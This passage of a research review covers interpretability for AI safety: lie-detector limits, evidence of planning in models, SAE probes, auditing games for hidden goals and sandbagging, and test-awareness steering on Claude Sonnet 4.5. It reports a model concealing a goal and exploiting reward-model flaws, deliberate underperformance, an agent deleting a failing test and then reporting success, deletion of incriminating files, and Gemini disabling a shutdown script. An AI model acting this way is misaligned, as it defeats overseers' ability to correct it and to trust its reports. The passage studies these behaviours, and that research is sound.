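1. To include a lie in a test, researchers must show that the model holds the contrary belief.
2. Showing this is itself a way of detecting the lie.
3. So the test can include only lies that researchers can already detect in at least one setting.

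The test leaves out lies that nobody can detect in any setting, which may be the most dangerous ones. A good score on other lies doesn't show how well a detector would do on these. Similarly, testing a new medical scan only on tumours that doctors had already found by other means wouldn't show whether it could find the ones they had missed.

Cooney and colleagues reduced the problem by verifying the belief in one place and testing most of the detectors in another. Their models state the hidden belief in their reasoning but deny it in their replies, and only the judge reads the reasoning. Because the models had been trained on such reasoning, the researchers also checked for signs of the belief in unfamiliar tasks. For example, a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, and the model must choose between *allé* for a man and *allée* for a woman. On such tasks,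 the models based on the newer Qwen followed the hidden belief 78% of the time. A score of 100% was unlikely because the models could give acceptable answers without using the belief.

This is much better evidence than a false reply alone, but it doesn't remove the circularity. The verified models all put their secret into words, and a model that deceives without doing so may differ internally. Smith and colleagues make the same point about labels taken from a chain of thought. Any deception the model didn't put into words would be labelled honest, and a detector that only recognised talk of deceiving people would get an excellent score.

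### Reasons to think progress is possible

Smith and colleagues don't think the problem is hopeless. Biologists have documented sophisticated deception in apes and crows, whose beliefs they can't observe directly either. For language models, Smith and colleagues recommend more experiments to rule out role-play and to learn when a model's beliefs persist across contexts.

The 2026 results partly support this cautious optimism. Detectors improved as models became more capable, and the "Did you lie?" probe kept part of its signal on models trained to lie, where the older methods had lost most of theirs. Cooney and colleagues suggest training detectors on a wide range of models with known hidden behaviours and reading several layers at once. Hopkins and colleagues found that training on more varied lies did not help their detectors, so variety alone may not be enough. EleutherAI would replace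 the single deception probe with several narrow ones, such as one that detects whether a model changed its mind partway through a task. The results of these probes would then be used to decide which detector should examine a reply.

Another proposal is to study models that take actions as well as talk. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and then reports that all the tests passed, the record of its actions is evidence of what it knew when it wrote the report. Smith and colleagues think such cases could be more convincing examples than a single conversation, though they expect many to be habits learned in training rather than strategies. EleutherAI warns that in long tasks an agent may also deceive by leaving things out, with no false sentence for a detector to flag. Labelling an omission requires knowing what the agent noticed and why it didn't mention it.

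## What has been found about planning?

Planning is easier to label than deception. If a model plans to end a line of verse with "rabbit", the word appears a few tokens later, so researchers don't have to work out what the model believes. They still need to rule out that the model chose the word only when it reached the end of the line.

A test for planning has to show that the model represents a future step and that this representation changes what it does now. A comment on the LessWrong post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gives a minimal example. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To write "An" instead of "A", it must already have selected a word that starts with a vowel.

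*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning into forward planning, where a model's representation of a later word causes it to write that word, and backward planning, where the representation also causes earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" and continues "is Austin" may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from naming the city. But the model would probably write "is" anyway, so this isn't backward planning.

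Predicting a model's future words from its activations is even weaker evidence of planning. A probe could predict the future output of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, though counting this way requires no plan. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) offers only this kind of evidence. Future tokens were readable from activations in two models, but the signal weakened sharply for tokens further ahead.

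### Rhymes in Claude

The best-known positive result comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. Its method, circuit tracing, trains a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million features. For each prompt, the researchers graph which features raised or lowered which others, then check the graph by suppressing or boosting features in Claude itself.

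"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a test in which researchers asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line, although the researchers had expected it to pick the rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead. The earlier words changed too, because the "rabbit" features had been promoting the comparison "like a". This meets both conditions for planning, since Claude represented a possible rhyme in advance and that representation influenced the words leading up to it.

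The researchers then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems. Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time, even when that spoiled the rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In the carrot poem, they also inserted "green" at each position in turn, and it had an effect only at the line break.

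Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not have planned the others, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features, so the rhyme result is good evidence that Claude can plan but poor evidence of how often it does. Across all the behaviours in the paper, they estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They called the published cases a biased sample and said that even these captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The estimate is informal, but few papers on demonstration tasks give any figure for how often the method failed.

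### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program and asked whether the network looks ahead by itself. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so researchers can patch the activations for one square at a time.

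In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. If the chess network Leela chooses the knight move because it foresees the rook move, information about h4 should affect that choice before any piece has moved there. The researchers altered each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, and copied activations from Leela's run on the altered puzzle into its run on the original. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network, to isolate whatever made Leela better.

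In layer 10, patching the square of the player's move after next lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important unrelated square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average. One attention head often carried information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. Setting that connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random parameters.

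This is strong evidence, and the researchers explained how they selected the puzzles. They began with 900,000, discarded those that the weaker network could solve or that Leela got wrong, and kept about 22,500. This selection made sacrifices like the one on g6 much more common. The effects were weaker in puzzles where Black's reply landed on a different square from White's first move. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines of play, but that this varies greatly with the position.

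In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) later examined puzzles that the network gets wrong. They decoded its preferred move after every layer and found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the winning move but the final output did not. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, since the future moves were present in the activations and patching them still affected the score of the right move. But most of the puzzles required a sacrifice, and the late layers shifted towards safer play. When they steered the network away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of them.

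Someone who had found the winning line inside the network would therefore have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions. Similarly, a monitor for a language model might find a representation of a harmful plan that another part of the model then overrides, so researchers also need to know what determines whether the model acts on a plan or on an alternative.

### Pushing boxes

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small maze. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Several groups have studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in way to simulate moves.

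Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read the network's intended moves, watched plans form, and changed its behavior by editing its activations. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on much harder levels, using a network with 1.29 million parameters. One of their probes predicted which way a box would move from each square, with over 90% accuracy up to 50 steps ahead. This is far longer than any plan researchers have found in a line of verse.

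Editing the activations to change a box's direction worked 49% of the time. Some of the failures were edits that would have pushed a box somewhere it could never leave, which the network tended not to follow. The success rate rose to 82% when the researchers counted a success if any of the other directions worked without trapping the box. A probe for the player's route also predicted fairly well, scoring 72 out of 100 compared with 86 for the boxes. But editing the route changed the player's behaviour only 7% of the time, so the network seems to plan mainly in terms of boxes.

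The network's plan also grew longer and more accurate when the researchers made it wait before its first move. Six extra steps of computation raised its success rate by 4.7%. When it didn't have to wait, it sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, and its plan changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times.

Bush and colleagues thought the planning process strongly resembled a search from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compares several complete plans and picks the best, though they had low confidence in this negative result. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Certain groups of activations each represent one direction of travel, and the network's weights extend a path forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with negative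 values at obstacles. A network could build a single plan this way without comparing it with another, so both groups may be right. This work comes closest to explaining how a network makes a plan, as well as showing that it has one.

### When do language models plan?

Outsiders can't repeat the rhyme experiment on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's parameters, so they have looked for planning in open models. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, followed the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word, so the model had improvised a good rhyme.

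The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, where it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, it wrote a comma after the name of the list because it was preparing to write the number that selects that element. When the researchers suppressed the feature for that number, the model closed the bracket instead. Of 60 tasks that the model could solve, the researchers found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. The results for the other 36 were unclear. Sometimes the planned word was already in the prompt, and sometimes suppressing a feature turned the program into nonsense, which could mean either that the researchers had removed a plan or that they had broken the model.

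*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) at first reported that the Claude result also held in Gemma-2-2B and a small Llama model. Inserting a feature for "around" into one Gemma poem raised the word's probability from about one in 20 million to 46%, but only at the last position before the rhyme. A model that improvises would also choose its word there. A July 2026 correction added that the same intervention at the line break had no effect in these models.

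In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a much more positive conclusion. They made steering vectors from lines with different rhymes and added them at the end of the first line. Without steering, one model followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

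To check that the middle of the second line prepared for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. The researchers called implicit planning a universal mechanism.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer is "an accountant". The largest model wrote "an" for over 80% of the prompts that needed it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Boosting the features for the planned noun helped the middle-sized models, which suggests that they had a weak version of the same mechanism.

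Hanna and Ameisen's results on couplets were mostly negative. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words leading up to it also changed, but they suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' result, though the tests were different. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering while the model chose the last word of the second line, so the steering may have produced the rhyme regardless of the words before it.

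Results also depend on where researchers intervene. *Where's the Plan?* copied activations between couplets with different rhymes, either at the rhyming word that ends the first line or at the line break after it. The table shows how often the second line then took the other couplet's rhyme.

| Model | Copied at the rhyming word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
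| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

At the line break, probes could detect the coming rhyme in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma-3 27B used it at that point. The figures come from five pairs of couplets, but the gap between Gemma-3 27B and the other models is very large. Maar and colleagues similarly found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma-3 27B and Gemma-2 9B.

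Copying activations at the rhyming word is harder to interpret. If the first line ends in "fright" and a researcher overwrites that word's activations with those for "fear", the model has in effect received a different word, and it may attend back to that word only when it needs a rhyme. Much of the evidence for universal planning comes from interventions at this position. The evidence that the middle of the line adapts is stronger, but it shows a milder kind of planning than that found in Claude, which had already selected particular words.

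Planning seems to increase with model size, but size alone isn't enough. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters doesn't use the line break, while a Gemma model with nine billion does. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training matters too. In ordinary pretraining, a model that fails to prepare for a word still sees the correct text at the next step, so training does little to penalize the failure. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage more planning. If so, agents trained on long tasks may plan more than these experiments suggest.

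### From rhymes to hidden plans

In all these experiments, researchers knew what kind of plan to look for. A couplet has to rhyme, a chess puzzle comes with its solution, and researchers can train a Sokoban probe on where the boxes ended up. Someone looking for a plan that a model is hiding would not know the goal or when the model would act on it. The Sokoban results show that long plans can be readable, but that network is tiny and only plays Sokoban.

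An agent that writes out its reasoning often states its plan there, and reading it takes much less work than tracing a circuit. Hanna and Ameisen point out that earlier researchers who induced models to scheme, meaning to work secretly towards their own goals, detected the scheming by reading the models' written reasoning. Examining a model's internals is most useful where that text leaves something out.

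Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five, in a prompt that said the user had got 4. Claude can't compute that cosine itself. It wrote down 0.8, and the graph showed that it had got this number by dividing the user's answer by five. The goal had shaped an earlier step, as it did when Claude wrote rhymes, but here the written reasoning hid this.

The researchers already suspected what they would find, however, and the graph didn't show why Claude relied on the hint. A simpler experiment also revealed that reliance. When they changed the user's answer, Claude's working changed to match, which anyone could have noticed without looking inside the model.

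Plans are also harder to study in longer tasks. An agent may keep its plan partly in its notes and rebuild the rest at each step, so no single set of activations would contain all of it. The studies of language models described here followed plans through a line of verse, a short answer or a short program, whereas an agent's plan might extend over hundreds of actions. Circuit tracing also starts from a particular output token, and a hidden goal may never produce one that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a broader action instead, such as the decision to make a certain suggestion, but researchers would first have to find a direction in the activations that represents it. Hanna and Ameisen couldn't try this because the Qwen models they studied struggled with such complex tasks.

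Harmful behaviour may not involve a plan either. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, a trick prompt led Claude to spell out "BOMB" from the initials of other words and then begin to explain how to make a bomb. The graph suggests that Claude built the word letter by letter without representing it beforehand, so a monitor for planned words would have had nothing to detect. The researchers warned that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, and that finding no problem in a model should only slightly reduce concern that it is dangerous.

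## Have interpretability tools helped with practical safety problems?

A company about to release a model can't trace a circuit for every prompt users might send. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to offer a dictionary of the model's concepts that researchers could build once and then search for anything alarming.

### From Arabic script to deception

In October 2023, researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break down the activity of the 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into several thousand features. They examined a few closely, including one that responded to Arabic script and another that responded to DNA sequences. By May 2024 they had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model already on sale. One of its features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs and in text in several languages. When the researchers fixed this feature's activation at several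 times its normal maximum, Claude kept bringing conversations back to the bridge and sometimes claimed to be the bridge. Anthropic let the public chat with this version for a day.

The company also published features with labels such as deception, sycophancy and bias. These were far more relevant to safety than a feature for a bridge, but their labels are much harder to check. A few lines of code can check whether a feature responds to Arabic script, but no program can reliably identify deception. A feature labeled "deception" may also activate on stories about liars but not when the model itself misleads someone. Anthropic cautioned against concluding much from the mere existence of such features.

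### Google DeepMind's tests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and in 2025 it published a test of whether SAEs were useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious safety goals, they should already let researchers do something that simpler tools didn't. The team tested them on detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak.

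The team compared two kinds of probe on Gemma 2 9B. An ordinary linear probe can use every activation at one layer, whereas a sparse probe can use only a few SAE features. The team expected the sparse probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts because it would be less likely to fit accidental patterns in its training data. They trained both kinds on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some test prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question.

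The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe with a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data at all. A sparse probe with about 20 features did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE had probably discarded information that the task requires.

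The SAE did help the team find a flaw in the data. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, and the SAE's features revealed that these also differed in formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. A probe could have scored well by detecting brackets. The team removed these differences before comparing the probes, so the SAE may have contributed to the linear probe's excellent result. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found accidental patterns about as well with simpler methods. Although they had wanted SAEs to win, they describe in a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until they found a strong enough alternative to compare them with.

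Other groups had reported poor results on steering and on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the test was a poor choice. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better sparse probes, because a classifier that depends on only a few concepts doesn't necessarily generalise better. Marks also didn't count a linear probe as interpretability if people use it only to sort prompts. In Marks's view, a fairer test would let a person inspect the features and decide which ones a classifier may use. Marks and others had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies. They found and removed the features that represented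 gender, without using data that isolated gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the decision rested on many results, not just this one. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, finding uses for them shouldn't be so hard. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described SAEs as good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but said that probes and steering vectors do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

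SAEs are therefore useful, but not as a complete dictionary of a model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variance in the data. If SAEs perform similarly on real models, a search that finds no alarming features is weak evidence that a model is safe.

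### A goal hidden on purpose

SAEs ought to do well at auditing a model for a hidden goal, because the auditor doesn't know which concept to look for. In early 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it, then asked teams who didn't know the goal to find it.

The goal concerned reward models, which score a model's replies during training. The researchers invented a list of mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and taught the model about them through made-up documents. The model learned to write replies that exploited these mistakes, whether or not the user would want such replies. It even exploited mistakes that it had only read about and had never been rewarded for exploiting in later training.

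Four teams tried to find a model's hidden goal. The three that had its parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount this result in their own benchmark, *AuditBench*.

This is better evidence than most demonstrations, because the teams didn't know the answer and could have failed. But it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. The successful teams could use both SAEs and the training data, which included documents describing the mistakes the model had learned to exploit. Marks later cited the game as a case where a simpler method, searching the training data by meaning, worked well. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. A company auditing its own model can search the training data, but an outside auditor may not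 be able to. There may also be no documents describing a goal that arose by accident.

A second game gave less reason for optimism. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a single team examined ten purpose-built models to find which were deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. Talking to the models wasn't enough to identify the sandbagging ones. SAEs and probes for sandbagging looked promising, but researchers tried them only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. According to the paper, these later results are not strong evidence that the methods would have won the game.

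### A model that recognised its tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them, while Sonnet 4.5 never did. But more than 80% of Sonnet 4.5's replies included a remark that it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic had to work out whether the model was better behaved or only better at recognising tests.

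To separate these explanations, researchers tried to suppress the recognition. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent it. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were steering vectors, each made from a single pair of prompts. In one pair, the first sentence said that the assistant was being tested and the second said that it was talking to a user. The researchers subtracted one direction at a time while the model responded, and repeated the experiment on two other sets of tests.

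| Test | Model mentions being tested | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with a direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one scenario, Claude normally refused to delete files that incriminated it. When one of the steering vectors was subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal refusal hadn't mentioned a test, which suggests that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it.

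The 8% or 9% figure was the highest result from 14 directions, so it shouldn't be taken as the model's true rate of misbehaviour. Most of the other directions gave between 1% and 5%, or had no effect. The researchers also chose the steering strength that gave the largest effect without making the model incoherent. Subtracting ten random SAE features at the same strength, as a control, caused no misaligned actions, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance. The researchers couldn't rule out that some of the directions also represent ethical behaviour, which would be a less interesting reason for the model to behave worse when they are subtracted.

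It was also unclear how much these directions matter when nobody intervenes on them. On an earlier version of the model, four of the SAE features predicted which replies would be misaligned slightly better than chance. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explains part of the improvement and that the model had also become better behaved in other ways. Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than Sonnet 4 even with the most effective direction subtracted. The result could also occur without deliberate deception, since noticing a test might simply remind Claude of its principles.

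The model's own words had first raised the suspicion. Outside testers at Apollo Research shared it, and Fortune (2025) reported that they couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Anthropic's experiment went further by changing the supposed cause, the model's awareness of being tested, and measuring the effect. This is a good example of interpretability helping with a decision about a real product, although it gave a range of possible effects and no reliable estimate of how the model behaves outside tests. Anthropic thought the findings strongly suggested that tests need to be more realistic.

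Nanda also concludes from the case that the ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer models contributed nothing and that a crude subtraction was enough. That is mostly fair, since nobody needed a circuit, but SAEs contributed a little more than this suggests. Researchers found the "fake or suspicious content" feature by looking for features that had become more active on these tests during training. In a separate set of longer conversations, subtracting it was one of the two interventions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The other was a steering vector.

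Anthropic has kept using these methods in its system cards. In one later card, researchers monitored features to investigate cases in which a model had left out concerning information about the company. Anthropic also discusses in that card how the model's internal representations of role-play and deception overlap, which would make a "deception" feature less reliable for detecting deception. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the Claude Sonnet 5 card that the model's activations largely distinguished tests from real use and that it talked about being tested much more than earlier models had, but that the effects on its behaviour seen so far were only modest.

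For the Claude Mythos 5 card, also from June 2026, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for thoughts that the model didn't put into words, such as reasoning about how a grader would score it. Such cases have no known answer to compare the tools' output with. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note in *Would this change your answer?* that Anthropic hedged most of these examples for that reason.

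### Problems that researchers solved from the outside

Researchers have been able to explain some alarming behaviour without examining activations. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems at a command line. The researchers told it that the machine would shut down when it asked for the next problem, before it had finished them all, but they left the shutdown script where it could disable it. Sometimes it did, even when they had explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown.

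Gemini sometimes kept working on maths problems instead of letting itself be shut down, which looked like self-preservation. DeepMind's interpretability team first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that Gemini was confused about which took priority, since it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. The team then added to the prompt that shutdown took precedence over everything else, and Gemini complied every time. The new instruction tested the explanation directly, so it matters more than the written reasoning, which can be misleading.

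In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts discusses the extreme sycophancy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. People noticed the problem from the model's replies. OpenAI traced its causes without any particular interpretability method and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to a circuit or to particular activations. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still couldn't point to a success story that would convince him about interpretability and safety. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment, published a month later, comes closer to such a story.

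Potts didn't see this as a reason to give up on the field. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing for now, but would also invest in interpretability for the long term. He expects behavioural tests to start failing as models are used in higher-stakes situations with more determined adversaries.

If these tools are mainly useful for suggesting explanations, it matters whether people would have thought of the same explanations without them. Karvonen and colleagues checked this with four published case studies of a natural-language autoencoder, a network that describes an activation in ordinary sentences. They described each puzzling behaviour to two Claude models and asked ten times for five possible causes. Another model then judged whether the published cause was among the first three guesses.

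| Puzzling behaviour | Cause found with the tool | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in Russian to an English prompt | Training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Gives the right answer despite a faulty calculator result | It had already worked out the answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | It had a rhyme in mind before starting the line | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
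| Repeats a wrong answer after reasoning to the right one | It had memorised the wrong answer in training | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the tool. Anthropic had already published its finding about rhymes in March 2025, so the newer model's training data may have included it. A guess is also much less valuable than evidence, and the researchers who traced Claude's rhymes had guessed wrong at first. But Karvonen and colleagues make a good case that coming up with explanations is now easy. They think researchers mostly need help choosing between explanations.

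### Are model organisms a new kind of easy task?

Much of the best evidence for these tools comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to have a known flaw. Knowing the flaw lets researchers check a tool's output, which is otherwise hard to judge. But training a flaw into a model may make the flaw unusually easy to find.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 such models, with one to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some gave bad advice, one loved cats and some were hiding a secret word. The method needs the model from before the extra training and works as follows:

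1. Run both versions on 10,000 random passages from the web, which have nothing to do with the flaw.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's activation from the retrained model's, and average the result over all the passages.
3. Translate this average difference into words, or add a multiple of it to the retrained model's activations while it answers ordinary prompts.

With a model that had learned false facts about baking, the activation difference translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers amplified this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started writing about cake. The researchers gave these results to GPT-5 and let it send five prompts to each version of the model. GPT-5 identified the general subject of the extra training for 91% of the models. Without the activation differences, it did so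 for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

That score is impressive, but Minder and colleagues mainly took it as a warning about the models. Every document in the extra training was about the same subject, so a model could improve its predictions by keeping that subject slightly active all the time, even at the start of an unrelated web page. When the researchers removed this constant signal, the models got worse at predicting the documents they had learned from. Two of the three models they tested also got better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the signal came from overfitting.

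Mixing unrelated text into the extra training weakened the traces, and even one unrelated passage for every ten relevant ones made a substantial difference. With equal amounts, GPT-5 could no longer identify the subject on average. In some cases, the mixing also made the model learn the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. A harmful tendency that developed during such training would probably be much harder to read from the traces than a narrow focus on cake.

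To test whether the tools still work when flaws are deliberately made harder to find, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B and gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. Some models learned the behaviour from documents that described it, and others from example conversations. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess to the behaviour. They trained some only to imitate replies that didn't reveal it, and also penalised others for confessing.

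An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its secret. It succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model. In the most helpful added tool, a second model wrote the beginnings of many different texts and the suspect model continued them outside the usual conversation format. This tool did not use activations, and it raised the success rate to 58%. The five tools that used the model's internals, including SAEs and steering vectors, raised the agent's success rate on some models and lowered it on others.

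| How the model learned its secret | Training against confession | Average change in success with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Imitation only | About 1 point |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | −3.8 points |

SAEs helped little overall, but there were exceptions. One model was quietly sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts by chatting with the model, and in eight of 16 with an SAE, whose features related to AI regulation and criticism of government. With several other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 attempts.

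The agent was part of the problem. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE produced features about competitive programming, yet the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A steering vector meant to make models more honest caused them to admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable investigators may get more out of the same tools. They also acknowledge that their models, like those Minder and colleagues studied, may be easier to audit than models whose faults developed by accident.

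If the same tool can help or do harm depending on how researchers planted the secret, success on one model organism is little evidence that the tool will work on another. According to the subtitle of *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), interpretability results on these models depend strongly on how researchers trained them. Researchers also tend to try new methods on such models first. For instance, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that reveals hidden behaviours by retraining the suspect model on a small, fixed set of examples. Researchers can use it without knowing what triggers the behaviour, but it has worked only in controlled settings so far, and nobody has compared it with other auditing methods.

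### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues collected odd behaviour that nobody had planted, mostly from models' responses to real users' prompts. They then had an AI agent look for the cause by editing the prompts. In one case, someone had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program in which a function produced whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which wrongly suggested that they were the limits of the range. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

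The researchers turned experiments like this into a prediction task. An AI model read the conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated whether the change would greatly change the behaviour. It could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations: an SAE, the natural-language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. All three had done well on model organisms.

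None of the tools improved the predictions. In trials with different settings on Gemma, the tools changed AUROC, the measure used earlier for lie detectors, by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. The results were qualitatively the same with two other predictor models. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings did not help either.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the odd behaviour, but lacked the connection between them. For changes that affected the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly described the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. This may explain the contrast with model organisms. If a model is hiding the word "gold", the concept is active in conversations that have nothing to do with gold, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. Gemma's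 mistake, however, came from two words visible in the prompt, so nothing in its activations seemed out of place.

This test is also biased towards convenient cases, because the researchers kept only behaviour with a clear cause that they could confirm by editing a prompt. Anyone with access to the model could make the same edit and see the result, without needing a tool to predict it. Karvonen and colleagues defend the task as a proxy for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. They also let the tools read activations but not change them, because changing them would be too close to running the experiment itself. That rule excludes steering, the method that had given Anthropic its most useful result on Sonnet 4.5.

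## Did easy tasks make people too confident?

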